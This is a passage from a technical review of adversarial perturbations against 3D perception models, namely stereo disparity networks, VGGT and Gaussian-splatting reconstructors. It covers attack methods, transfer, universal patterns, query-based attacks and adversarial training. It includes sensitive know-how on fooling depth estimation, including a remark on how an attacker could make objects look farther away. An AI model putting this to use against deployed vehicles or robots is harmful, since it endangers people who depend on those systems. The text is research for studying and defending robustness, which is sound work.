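The forty-step attack did more damage than the one-step attack with smaller changes. On PSMNet at 0.02, its perturbations were less than half as large in total. Perturbing only one image of the pair also worked, though it was generally less effective than perturbing both. A one-step change to the left image raised PSMNet's error to 97%, and many-step attacks on a single image raised the error above 90% on both PSMNet and DeepPruner.

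At the smallest budget, the damage was mostly in the sky, in foliage and on uniform surfaces. At 0.02 it spread to textured areas. Cars and people often kept their outlines in the disparity map while their estimated distances changed. The attack did not control which objects moved or where they went, and the later studies of faint stereo perturbations were also untargeted. Researchers have used faint perturbations to make a chosen car vanish from the output of single-image networks, but nobody seems to have done this with a stereo network.

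### Why the true match does not protect the network

In a stereo pair, a textured point that both cameras can see has one correct match, which gives its depth without any training. Wong and colleagues use networks only to fill in places where matching fails, such as blank walls or areas only one camera can see. A faint perturbation leaves the correct match in the images, so a network that works by matching points should still find it.

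A simple untrained matcher shows how far this intuition holds. It slides a small patch of the left image along the same row of the right image and picks the shift with the smallest average difference in pixel values. In a perfect pair, the correct shift scores 0. With a budget of ε per image, an attacker can raise that score to at most 2ε by moving the left values one way and the right values the other. The attacker can also lower a wrong shift's score by at most 2ε. A wrong shift that originally scored c can therefore win only when c − 2ε is less than 2ε, so c must be below 4ε.

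At a budget of 0.02, this limit is 0.08, or about 20 levels out of 255. The edge of a dark windscreen against white bodywork differs from its neighbours by much more than that, so the matcher would be safe there. Clear sky and plain asphalt differ by much less, so the perturbation can determine the match there. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and differences in noise and exposure between real cameras reduce the safe margin. Even so, the networks' errors reached 100%, including in textured areas, which shows that they lose information a crude method would keep.

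Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, found that the information needed for matching is lost in the encoder. They attacked the same three networks with one fixed pattern for all image pairs and followed the features of truly matching points through the encoder. In clean images, the left and right features of such a point stayed well correlated from layer to layer. In perturbed images they became less correlated, increasingly so in deeper layers. Although the pixels still matched, the features that the network compares no longer did.

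Their other results partly support the intuition. The pattern computed for AANet caused errors on 73% of sky pixels and 59% of vegetation pixels, but on only 17% of car pixels and 14% of truck pixels. Sky is blank and foliage is repetitive, so matching provides little information there and the network relies on what it learned in training. The lower error rates on vehicles are reassuring for driving, though an average over the whole scene hides them.

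Berger and colleagues also tested explicit matching more directly by comparing PSMNet with DeepPruner, which is essentially PSMNet with a matching step added. At a budget of 0.02, patterns computed for each network gave PSMNet an error of 87.7% and DeepPruner 52.7%. Replacing 25 of PSMNet's ordinary layers with deformable convolutions, which learn where to sample their input instead of using a fixed grid, reduced its error to 52.1%. With both changes, the error was 39.5%. Matching therefore helps, but it did not protect DeepPruner from the forty-step attack on individual pairs, which raised its error to 100%.

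### Driving the left and right features apart

If mismatched features are what breaks a stereo network, an attacker can aim for them directly. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, do this with an extra term in the loss. They take a feature map of the left image, F_L, and the corresponding map of the right image, and shift the right map by the disparity so that matching points line up. Calling the shifted map F_R′, the term for each point is

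1 − (F_L · F_R′) / (|F_L| |F_R′|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, so the term is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker maximizes the term together with the ordinary disparity error. The table gives the average disparity error on KITTI, in pixels, after a many-step attack.

| Network | Clean pair | Disparity error only | With the feature term |
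|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 0.42 | 48.4 | 163.7 |
| DeepPruner | 0.45 | 179.1 | 179.3 |
| CREStereo | 0.61 | 26.4 | 84.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 219% is for CREStereo. AANet's error grew more, by 238%, while DeepPruner's did not change, probably because the older attack had already pushed its predictions close to the largest disparity it can output. An error of 84 pixels in the near direction would make a car 20 m away appear less than 4 m away.

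This casts the most doubt on AANet's reputation as the most robust of the three original networks. In the same test, the new loss raised AANet's share of wrong pixels from 83% to over 99%, so part of its earlier advantage came from a weaker attack. With only one attack step, the new loss raised AANet's average error from 2.9 to 21.5 pixels, but CREStereo's only from 1.66 to 1.70.

Wang and colleagues also tried the feature term alone on different layers. Early layers generally worked best, which they explain by the mismatch spreading to everything computed afterwards. The average similarity of matching features fell by 10% in AANet, 21% in DeepPruner and 29% in CREStereo. Yet CREStereo made the smallest depth errors, so feature similarity cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that CREStereo's coarse-to-fine refinement dampens the perturbation, which would fit these results, but they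 did not test this separately.

### Transfer and universal patterns

Wong and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on each of their three networks transferred to the other two. A plain many-step attack with a budget of 0.02 gave the following D1 values, in per cent.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on PSMNet | Tested on DeepPruner | Tested on AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
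| DeepPruner | 31.2 | 100 | 5.8 |
| AANet | 48.1 | 22.3 | about 87 |

Every perturbation raised the error of the networks it was transferred to, but it lost most of its effect in the transfer. One-step perturbations transferred better than many-step ones, and those from DeepPruner and AANet gave PSMNet errors of 55% and 54%. Wong and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer of many-step attacks to overfitting. Randomly resizing and padding the images during the attack reduced the problem. Perturbations from AANet transferred best in the table, but those from PSMNet generally transferred best on a second set of 34 KITTI pairs, so the ranking of source networks is uncertain.

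Perturbations against stereo networks transferred better than targeted perturbations against single-image networks. Wong and colleagues suggest that this is because disparity does not depend on the type of object, so a cat and a tree one metre away have the same disparity. The comparison is confounded, however, because the stereo attacks were untargeted, and untargeted attacks also transferred better between single-image networks.

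An attacker can compute a pattern that works on every pair once and then simply add it to the images, whereas Wong and colleagues needed about 30 seconds of computation per pair. Berger and colleagues built such a pattern from one tile of 64 × 64 pixels for each camera, repeated across the whole image. They went through about 47,000 KITTI pairs once, averaged the gradient over all copies of the tile, and updated the tiles slightly after each pair. This took between 5.5 and 12 hours, depending on the network.

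At a budget of 0.02, the tiles raised the D1 error from 1.5% to 48% on AANet, from 1.3% to 53% on DeepPruner and from 4.3% to 88% on PSMNet. At 0.005, the errors were 8%, 9% and 29%, and at 0.002 the tiles had almost no effect. A universal pattern is weaker than a many-step perturbation made for one image pair, but close in strength to a single-step one, and slightly stronger than it on AANet.

The tiles also transferred well. The AANet tile produced an error of 53% on DeepPruner, as much as DeepPruner's own tile, and 62% on PSMNet. The many-step perturbations made for individual image pairs produced errors of only 22% and 48% when transferred between the same networks. Averaging over thousands of scenes probably leaves a pattern that exploits what the networks have in common. *Universal adversarial perturbations* similarly reports that, in image classification, a pattern made for VGG-19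 fooled each of the other networks on more than 53% of images.

Repeating a small tile was important for transfer to new scenes. When Berger and colleagues optimized a pattern for the full image, it took on the shape of a road. On FlyingThings3D, a synthetic data set of floating objects, the full-size pattern from KITTI gave AANet an error of 36%, compared with 46% for the tile. The networks in that test had also been trained on different data, so the tile transferred to both new scenes and new weights.

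Most of these attacks made the scene look too close. Berger and colleagues' tile moved the most common disparity from about 2 pixels to about 50, and Wang and colleagues' stronger attack moved it to about 180, which would put a surface roughly 2 m from a full-size KITTI camera. Berger and colleagues suspect that the training data cause the bias. A simpler explanation is that most true disparities are small and none can fall below zero, so an attack that maximizes the disparity error can raise disparities much further than it can lower them. A vehicle that relied on such an output would be more likely to brake unnecessarily than to hit something. An attacker who wanted a collision would need to make objects look farther away, which at long range takes only a small change in disparity, as the first table shows.

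Wang and colleagues claim that perturbations made with a network not trained for stereo can transfer to stereo networks. They maximized their feature term on ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, and gave the perturbed pairs to the stereo networks. The share of wrong pixels on AANet rose from 1.1% to about 6.7%, a 507% increase. It reached about 6.8% on DeepPruner and about 5.2% on CREStereo. The attacker does not need the target network, but does need some estimate of depth, in the form of a disparity map, to line up the features.

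### Training on perturbed pairs

Wong and colleagues fine-tuned each network on a mixture of clean image pairs and pairs with one-step perturbations. PSMNet's error against the original perturbations at a budget of 0.02 fell from 97.3% to 2.7%, but its error against new one-step perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network was 13.8%. Training with the smallest budget, 0.002, left errors of 27% against the old perturbations and 24% against new ones. Accuracy on clean pairs fell by about 0.4 percentage points at most. Adversarial training usually reduces classifiers' accuracy more than this, and Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometric information in the image pair.

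The experiment's weak point is that both training and testing used single-step attacks. Classifiers trained only on one-step perturbations can still fail completely against PGD, and the forty-step attack was much stronger than the single-step one on the original networks. The errors reported after training are therefore better read as a lower limit on the errors an attacker could cause.

Berger and colleagues got a similar result with universal tiles. After fine-tuning, the error against the old tile fell to about 3% or 4% on all three networks. But tiles computed for the fine-tuned networks raised the error back to 26% on AANet, 32% on DeepPruner and 36% on PSMNet.

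### What holds for current networks

All the attacks above perturb the two images separately. This requires access to both camera feeds, because a real object looks nearly the same to both cameras. Liu and colleagues instead optimized a visible patch that appears in both images at exactly the shift its true distance requires. They tested it on nine networks, including the recent RAFT-Stereo, Monster and Mocha. Most of the attacks that used the networks' weights still caused large errors inside the patch. This is strong evidence against the idea that a true match protects the network, since the two views of the patch agree.

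Transfer, however, nearly disappeared. Liu and colleagues attacked each of the four stages in turn and tried all 72 combinations of source and target network. Patches that attacked the features failed to reach a D1 of 10% in 61 combinations, and patches that attacked the last two stages failed in all 72. Attacking several networks together did not help. They conclude that earlier claims about transfer through features were too optimistic. But their patch covers only about 9% of the image, while the faint patterns cover all of it, so the smaller area may explain the failure as much as the agreement between views does. Their alternative, a search through repeated, hollow patterns, transferred much better, but those patterns are plainly visible.

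There is less evidence on how faint perturbations affect the newest models. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) noted that the field had no standard benchmark for the robustness of disparity networks and built *DispBench*, which covers adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions. *FoundationStereo* (2025) introduced a large stereo model meant to work on new scenes without further training, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to have attacked it with imperceptible perturbations. The model's inference code is public, so a white-box test should be feasible.

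Even without an attacker, FoundationStereo performs poorly on reflective and transparent surfaces and produces unstable disparities along the image borders, according to *PromptStereo* (2026), which introduces a competing model. Mirrors and glass break the assumption that both cameras see the same surface point, so the model cannot determine depth there by matching and has to rely on its training. If the older networks are a guide, these weak regions would be the first places to look for a faint perturbation that works.

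## Perturbing models that reconstruct a scene from several views

Unlike a stereo network, a feed-forward reconstruction model receives images from unknown positions, so it has to estimate the cameras as well as the scene. The best-known example is the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer (VGGT), which researchers at the University of Oxford and Meta released with its weights in 2025. Two studies from 2026 use faint perturbations to attack such models. One attacks VGGT, and the other attacks models that output a scene ready for rendering.

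### What VGGT takes in and puts out

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of about 1.2 billion parameters that takes one to several hundred images. For each image, it outputs nine numbers describing the camera (four for rotation, three for position and two for field of view), a depth map, and a point map, which gives the 3D position of the surface seen at each pixel. All the point maps use the first camera as the origin, so together they form one point cloud of the scene. The network processes ten images in about 0.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

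The images don't determine the overall scale of a scene, so VGGT's developers had to choose one. They divided all lengths in each training scene by the average distance of its points from the first camera. VGGT therefore learned to output scenes in which that average is about 1, which helps in interpreting the attack results below.

VGGT cuts each image into patches, and its backbone, DINOv2, turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers describing it. The tokens pass through 24 pairs of attention layers. In each pair, one layer exchanges information only between tokens of the same image, and the other exchanges it between tokens of all the images. Each layer gives pairs of tokens a score, converts each token's scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' contents.

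Suppose a patch in the first view scores 5 against its true match in the second view and 2 and 1 against two wrong patches. Softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, converts these scores to weights of 94%, 5% and 2%. If a perturbation of the second view lowers the true match's score to 3 and raises the first wrong patch's score to 4, the weights become 26%, 71% and 4%. The patch in the first view then takes most of its information from the wrong place, although none of its own pixels changed. These scores are invented, but the mechanism is real. It also gives the depth in one view a gradient with respect to the pixels of every other view, which an attacker can follow.

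### How far VGGT relies on geometry

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, asked whether VGGT works like a classical reconstruction program, which matches points between images and computes the cameras from the matches. If the relative position of two cameras is known, a point in one image can appear only along a particular line in the other. A 3 × 3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, encodes these lines. Matching points x₁ and x₂ satisfy

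x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

VGGT's training never uses F, but Bratulić and colleagues trained small networks to predict it from VGGT's internal camera tokens, one layer at a time. The error dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14. Matching between the images began slightly earlier, and from about layer 10 to layer 16, many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) gave their highest weight to the correct matching patch. Switching off only four of these heads in one layer badly damaged the predicted camera geometry, but switching off heads in random early or late layers had little effect. The team notes that the heads may do other things too, so the experiment doesn't prove that matching alone produces the geometry. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers*, another 2025 study, also found that VGGT's global attention concentrates on a small number of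 patch pairs, like a table of matches.

These models do more than match points between views. In 40 synthetic scenes, Bratulić and colleagues covered some patches in one of two images. The number of attention heads that found the right match for a hidden patch fell by about half, but the estimated camera geometry barely changed. The model had filled in the hidden content, possibly because DINOv2's training included reconstructing masked content. Wang and colleagues also found that VGGT could recover a scene from two photographs that did not overlap, and that it gave an oil painting the depth of the scene it depicts, even though the canvas is flat.

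Filling in helps when the guess is right, but it also lets VGGT output a complete scene with little support from the images. Its training can't resolve every ambiguity. When Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical symmetric objects in a circle, VGGT could tell the views apart from the shadows, but without shadows it failed, as did the classical methods. Visible symmetric backgrounds can mislead pose estimation in real scenes through a similar ambiguity.

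### A network that writes the perturbations

PGD must be rerun for every new scene, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through VGGT. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) trains a second network, MVAP-G, that takes all views of a scene and outputs a separate perturbation for each in one pass. Mathew and colleagues had also trained a network to attack depth estimators, but theirs produced one fixed pattern for all images.

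The generator divides the views into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Its attention layers give each patch information from its own view and all the others, so the perturbation to one view can depend on the rest. Song and colleagues call this cross-view adversarial alignment. A final stage turns the patch features into pixel changes, and the program clips these to the budget ε.

The loss is the average distance of VGGT's predicted points from the origin:

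L = (1/N) Σ ‖p‖

Minimizing this loss pulls the whole point cloud into the first camera. This needs no measured depth or carefully built target, and every point has an obvious direction to move in. Song and colleagues took the idea from their earlier *Geometry Cloak* (2024), which was meant to prevent 3D reconstruction of copyrighted images. VGGT's scenes normally have an average distance of about 1, so a loss of 0.008 means the scene has shrunk to less than 1% of its usual size.

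Strictly, this is a targeted attack, but a collapsed scene is useless to an attacker who wants to deceive a robot. A program that checked the average distance of the points would also detect the collapse immediately.

During training, the generator perturbs a set of images, VGGT reconstructs the scene from them, and the gradient of L passes back through VGGT to update the generator. VGGT's own weights stay fixed. A second term penalizes visible changes. Song and colleagues trained on single photographs from the COCO data set for 4 million iterations, adding the second term after 2.4 million. They then fine-tuned on sets of 2 to 10 frames from seven 3D data sets of real and synthetic scenes, indoor and outdoor. Training took about 20 days in total on one consumer graphics card. The attacker needs VGGT's weights only during training.

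### What the attack on VGGT achieved

Song and colleagues measured the damage with the Chamfer distance between the clean and attacked point clouds. To compute it, they averaged the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, did the same in the opposite direction, and combined the two averages. A higher value means more damage. The table gives some of their results.

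| Perturbation | ImageNet, 1 view | LLFF, 1 view | LLFF, 25 views | CO3D, 1 view | CO3D, 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.505 | 0.912 | 0.982 | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| Universal pattern | 0.556 | 0.940 | 1.043 | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.349 | 1.841 | 1.834 | 1.442 | 1.913 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.584 | 1.842 | 1.925 | 1.889 | 2.00 |
| Generator, one pass | 1.611 | 1.975 | 1.910 | 1.995 | 2.047 |

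CO3D was among the training data, so ImageNet and LLFF are better tests of whether the generator works on unfamiliar images. It works on both, with scores close to its CO3D scores or to PGD's.

Song and colleagues write that large models such as VGGT resist naive adversarial perturbations, but in their table VGGT resisted random noise and the universal pattern, not PGD. Twenty steps of PGD reached at least 93% of the generator's score in all twelve combinations of data set and view count, and slightly exceeded it on LLFF with 25 views, although they write that the generator did best everywhere. PGD also had not finished after 20 steps, since their loss curves show that it needed more than 25 to reach the loss that the generator reaches in one pass.

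The evidence on the universal pattern is also weaker than it looks. The pattern scored barely better than noise, and on CO3D sometimes worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to a fixed pattern's inability to adapt to several views, and say its effect falls sharply in multi-view settings. In their table, however, its score rises slightly with more views on LLFF and stays flat on CO3D. They compared against an older universal method designed for classifiers, so a pattern built like Berger and colleagues' repeated stereo tiles might do better against VGGT.

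The paper also calls the noise scores negligible, which is puzzling because they range from 0.5 to almost 1, while the distance in its PGD example starts at 0.02. Either VGGT is quite sensitive to noise or the noise was strong.

The attack scores seem to be near the top of the scale. If all attacked points sat at the origin, the clean points would be about 1 away from them on average, and the attacked points would be somewhat less than 1 from the nearest clean surface. With unsquared distances, the two would sum to between 1 and 2. Scores around 1.9 fit an almost complete collapse, which may be why PGD and the generator score so similarly.

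But the Chamfer distance cannot show whether the scene's shape survived. A cloud shrunk a hundredfold with its proportions intact would also lie near the origin, and it would be just as valid a reconstruction because the images don't determine scale. When Wang and colleagues tested VGGT's accuracy, they first aligned each predicted cloud with the true one. Song and colleagues describe no such step. Their pictures show reconstructions falling apart, and they plot errors in the depth maps and camera poses, with the pose errors averaged over 100 CO3D scenes of eight views each. These results suggest that the shape is damaged. They trained the generator only on the point cloud, and they attribute the damage to depth and pose to the backbone that all three outputs share. The paper has no table for depth or pose, so only the point cloud has a full comparison against PGD and the universal pattern.

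The generator's clear advantage is speed. PGD took between 25 and 200 seconds per scene, depending on the number of views, while the generator took between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds. The generator also needed less than 14 GB of graphics memory, while PGD needed about 30 GB. An attacker with only a few scenes would still do better with PGD, which could attack roughly 8,600 scenes at its slowest rate, or 69,000 at its fastest, in the 20 days it takes to train the generator. The generator makes sense for video, where the scene changes before PGD can finish.

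It is less certain that the changes are invisible. The paper's main text does not give ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, but it reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.8 decibels between clean and perturbed images. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared difference between two images, and higher values mean closer images. A value of 29.8 corresponds to a typical change of a little over eight levels out of 255, so ε must have been at least that large, whereas Wong and colleagues tested a limit of five levels on 28 viewers. Song and colleagues rely on image-quality scores, including a perceptual distance, and on printed examples instead of viewers.

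Adding the penalty for visible changes did not weaken the attack. The Chamfer distance was 1.75 without the penalty, when the typical change was about 25 levels, and 1.78 with it. In the same tests, pretraining the generator on single photographs raised the distance from 0.58 to 1.40, and a better output stage raised it to 1.68. Cross-view attention added only 0.07, but these figures are averages over one, two and four views, and it has the least information to combine when there are few views.

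### From radiance fields to Gaussian splatting

Attacks on 3D reconstruction began with models that reconstruct a scene so it can be viewed from new angles. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a small network that stores one scene by returning a colour and a density for any point in space. Generalizable NeRFs handle new scenes without retraining. Song and colleagues list several earlier attacks on NeRFs, including NeRFool (2023), which targets generalizable NeRFs, and NerFail (2024), a multi-view attack that they say struggles when the viewpoint varies. They argue that the iterative optimization these attacks need is incompatible with feed-forward models, but their own results with PGD, an iterative attack, show that it works on these models, though slowly.

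Gaussian splatting has largely replaced NeRF because it renders in real time. It represents a scene as a large collection of soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a position, a size and orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the program takes the Gaussians along its line of sight from front to back and blends them:

I = Σⱼ cⱼ αⱼ Πₗ₍ₗ₎₍<ⱼ₎ (1 − αₗ)

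Here cⱼ is the colour of Gaussian j and αⱼ is its opacity, and the product runs over all Gaussians l in front of it. Suppose a Gaussian with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.5 stands in front of a fully opaque one with brightness 0.9. The pixel's brightness is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the front Gaussian's opacity rises to 0.9, the pixel darkens to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27, although neither Gaussian has moved.

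The original Gaussian splatting method optimizes the Gaussians separately for each scene. An earlier attack, Poison-splat, alters the input images so that this optimization requires more computation. Feed-forward splatting models instead predict the Gaussians in one pass, typically one Gaussian per input pixel, so two 256 × 256-pixel images would give 131,072 Gaussians.

### Attacking the rendered image with gradients

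Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked three feed-forward splatting models in *AdvSplat*, posted in March. DepthSplat needs the camera positions, but NoPoSplat and AnySplat do not. Each model received two images of a scene from RE10K or DL3DV, two data sets of indoor and outdoor scenes.

The model reconstructs the scene from two images and renders it from the same two camera positions. The attacker maximizes the difference between these renderings and the input images. This loss is the mean squared pixel difference plus 0.05 times LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. The attack needs no measured depth or extra photographs.

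Fifty steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 ruined the renderings. On RE10K, DepthSplat's PSNR against the true images fell from 21.1 to 6.8 decibels, so the typical pixel error rose from about 22 to about 116 out of 255. NoPoSplat's PSNR fell from 22.5 to 8.8 and AnySplat's from 18.9 to 10.2. On DL3DV, the three models' PSNRs fell from between 19 and 22 to 6.5, 11.4 and 14.4, respectively. DepthSplat had the lowest PSNR under attack on both data sets, even though it was given the true camera positions.

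These numbers are evidence that the rendered images are wrong, but not that the geometry is. As in the opacity example, a model can place every surface correctly and still render a very different image. Qiao and colleagues report drastic changes in the Gaussians' colours and opacities. They also found that the two models without known cameras sometimes shifted the whole scene, so that the view rendered from a given position was not the one requested. Both faults worsen PSNR and LPIPS, which don't distinguish between them. Separately measuring how far the Gaussians moved would tell us more about depth.

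### Attacking through queries alone

An attacker without the model's weights can still submit images and look at the renderings. Qiao and colleagues tried two ways of searching for perturbations with only this access.

Their gradient-based method estimates the gradient using natural evolution strategies. It renders the scene twice, once with a small random pattern u added to the image and once with u subtracted, and the difference between the two losses gives the slope along u. After doing this for 40 random patterns, it averages the patterns, weighting each by its slope, and takes an ordinary PGD step along the result.

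The gradient-free method, CMA-ES, draws 40 candidate perturbations from a normal distribution in each round, ranks them by loss and keeps the best 20. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards these 20, giving the best ones the most weight, and adjusts the spread. Because it uses only the ranking, a jagged loss affects it less.

The number of pixel values limits both methods. Two colour images of 256 × 256 pixels contain 393,216 values, and 40 random directions give very little information about a gradient in that many dimensions. Qiao and colleagues therefore search in frequency space. They split each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block's 64 values as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to finely checkered. They vary only the nine smoothest patterns, 3 × 3 out of 8 × 8, which reduces the search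 to 55,296 dimensions, about a seventh as many, and then convert the result back to pixels.

By a rough calculation, a gradient estimated from 40 random directions in D dimensions has a cosine of about √(40/D) with the true gradient. That is 0.010 for all pixel values and 0.027 for the smooth patterns alone. Searching only the smooth patterns gives a more accurate estimate within them but misses whatever part of the gradient lies in the finer patterns. It therefore does better only if the smooth patterns hold more than their proportional share of the squared gradient, which is 9/64, or 14%. Apparently they do, since both methods reached a higher loss in frequency space than in pixel space with the same number of queries.

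The table gives LPIPS on RE10K for all three attacks at a budget of 8/255, where higher values mean worse renderings.

| Model | Clean | PGD with the weights | Estimated gradient | Gradient-free search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.514 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.692 | 0.417 | 0.549 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.561 |

The query attacks came close to PGD on two of the models. On DL3DV, they came close only on AnySplat. The gap was wider on DepthSplat, where the estimated gradient gave 0.448 and PGD gave 0.625. NoPoSplat was the only model on which gradient-free search beat gradient estimation. Qiao and colleagues suggest that training on two data sets made NoPoSplat's gradients harder to estimate, but they did not test this.

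Both searches need a very large number of queries. Each ran for 10,000 rounds, whereas PGD needed 50 steps. The gradient-free method uses 40 renderings per round, or 400,000 in all, and the gradient estimate uses two per pattern, or 800,000 in all. At the 0.05 seconds VGGT's backbone takes for two images, 800,000 queries would take about 11 hours for a single scene. Qiao and colleagues call their attacks query-efficient, which is fair relative to searching over pixels, but a commercial service would probably notice that many near-identical requests. Perturbations borrowed from another splatting model required no queries, but they lowered PSNR by at most 1.1 decibels.

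The attacks can weaken sharply when the budget is smaller. Qiao and colleagues varied the budget for DepthSplat on one scene from each data set. On the RE10K scene, both methods left PSNR near 23.6 at 2/255, but at 4/255 the estimated gradient lowered it to 6.0 and the gradient-free search to 9.9. The decline was more gradual on the DL3DV scene. At 16/255, PSNR on the RE10K scene rose from 4.4 back to 7.2 for the estimated gradient, because the model rendered almost pure white and the real scene contained many pale pixels. LPIPS kept getting worse, so PSNR alone would have made the stronger attack look weaker.

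Smooth perturbations might also survive JPEG compression better than ordinary PGD patterns, since JPEG uses the same 8 × 8 transform and mostly discards fine detail. AdvSplat does not test this.

### More views, and perturbing only some of them

Adding views could help both the defender and the attacker. Each extra image adds evidence about the same surfaces, and a classical program can discard matches that disagree with the majority. But each one also gives an attacker who perturbs every image about half a million more pixel values to change, at a typical VGGT resolution of 518 × 336.

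In the VGGT results, the two effects roughly cancel. The generator's score on LLFF was 1.975 with one view and 1.910 with 25, and on CO3D it rose slightly. PGD gained a little on both data sets. Coordinating the perturbations across views seems to matter. When Song and colleagues removed the generator's cross-view attention, the attack weakened as the number of views grew, and with 32 views VGGT recovered fragmented but recognizable shapes. More views therefore helped VGGT resist perturbations generated separately for each image. PGD avoids this problem because its gradient covers all the images together. AdvSplat always used two images, so its results don't show the effect of adding views.

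Both attacks perturb every image. Attacks on only some of the images matter most when, for example, one contributor to a shared photo collection is malicious. In the stereo experiments, perturbing one image of a pair broke two of the three networks. For VGGT, the closest evidence comes from non-adversarial lighting changes. Bratulić and colleagues changed the lighting in one image or both, and counted a failure when matching points missed their predicted lines by more than about 10 pixels. Under extreme changes, such as neon colours or light from directly above, VGGT failed more often when only one image had changed, and did well when both had. Consistency between views evidently matters more than natural appearance. An attacker who controls one image might therefore do considerable damage by making it inconsistent with the rest, though these lighting changes are far larger than any perturbation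 discussed here.

Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of bad input, unrelated photographs, in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*. They mixed 30 images of a scene with 10, 30 or 50 images of other places. VGGT's last layer gave the unrelated images much less attention than the real ones, and their features resembled the others less, though nobody had trained it to reject images. The unrelated images still made the camera and geometry estimates worse. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, from July 2026, also traces the signal for whether two views overlap to VGGT's late layers. By then, the middle layers have already exchanged information between the images, which may be why low attention in the last layer doesn't prevent the errors.

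Han and colleagues used this signal to filter images. They run VGGT once, drop every image whose attention or feature score falls below a fixed threshold, and run it again on the rest. This improved the reconstructions on all their data sets. The filter would be less dependable against a perturbed image, which still shows the right scene and so may well pass the threshold. An attacker with the weights could also add the score to the loss to keep it high.

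## How vision-language models misjudge depth without any attack

A vision-language model usually has to judge depth from pictorial cues in one photograph, without the extra views that let a stereo network or VGGT match points. The driving networks in the 2020 attacks had learned that things lower in the image are nearer, and many vision-language models give answers that fit the same rule even where the scene breaks it. An attacker might need only a small perturbation to cause an error that the model is already prone to make. The studies below cannot confirm this, because they measure how often models misjudge depth in ordinary photographs and rendered scenes without adversarial perturbations.

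The nearer object usually appears lower and larger in an image, but both cues can fail at once. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.5 m above the floor. A mug 10 cm tall is on a shelf 1.3 m high and 2 m away, and a chair 90 cm tall is on the floor 4 m away. The mug's base appears 70 pixels below the horizon, and the mug is 35 pixels tall. The chair's feet appear about 260 pixels below the horizon, and the chair is about 160 pixels tall. Both cues therefore suggest that the chair is nearer, although the mug is at half the distance. Other cues, such as the familiar size of a mug, would correct the mistake. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) lists nine cues in all, including occlusion, shadows, texture, haze and converging lines.

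A model follows a cue if its answers change with the cue while the depth order stays the same. Ordinary test sets hide this because the cues are often right. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen used photographs with measured depth and found that when one of two objects was clearly lower in the image, it was nearer in 76% of pairs, while a clearly larger object was nearer in only 58%.

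### Photographs where height and depth disagree

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions of two standard benchmarks by whether the farther object appeared higher in the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, 976 questions fit this pattern and 129 contradicted it, so always treating the higher object as the farther one would give the right answer 88% of the time. Molmo-7B, an open model, answered 63.5% of the fitting questions correctly and 34.9% of the conflicting ones. The table gives the accuracy of several models in per cent. Rows that list a number of examples are for models that the team trained further on a mix of five spatial data sets.

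| Model | EmbSpatial, cue agrees | EmbSpatial, cue conflicts | CV-Bench, cue agrees | CV-Bench, cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| + 400,000 examples | 62.7 | 27.1 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| + 2 million | 65.3 | 39.5 | 90.6 | 72.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| + 80,000 examples | 57.7 | 15.5 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| + 2 million | 60.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
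| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| + 2 million | 60.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Min and colleagues write that the bias intensifies with more spatial training data. On EmbSpatial, this holds at full scale only for Qwen2.5-VL, whose gap grew from 22 to 37 points. The gaps of Molmo and NVILA first widened to 36 and 42 points, but with 2 million examples they were slightly narrower than at the start. On CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL's gap shrank from 20 to 8 points, mostly because its accuracy on the easy questions fell. The sets of conflicting questions are also small. CV-Bench has only 65, so one answer shifts the result by 1.5 points.

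RoboRefer builds on the same base model as NVILA, but its developers trained it on more than 20 million samples, some with measured depth. It was the most accurate model on the conflicting questions of both benchmarks, but its EmbSpatial gap was still 27 points.

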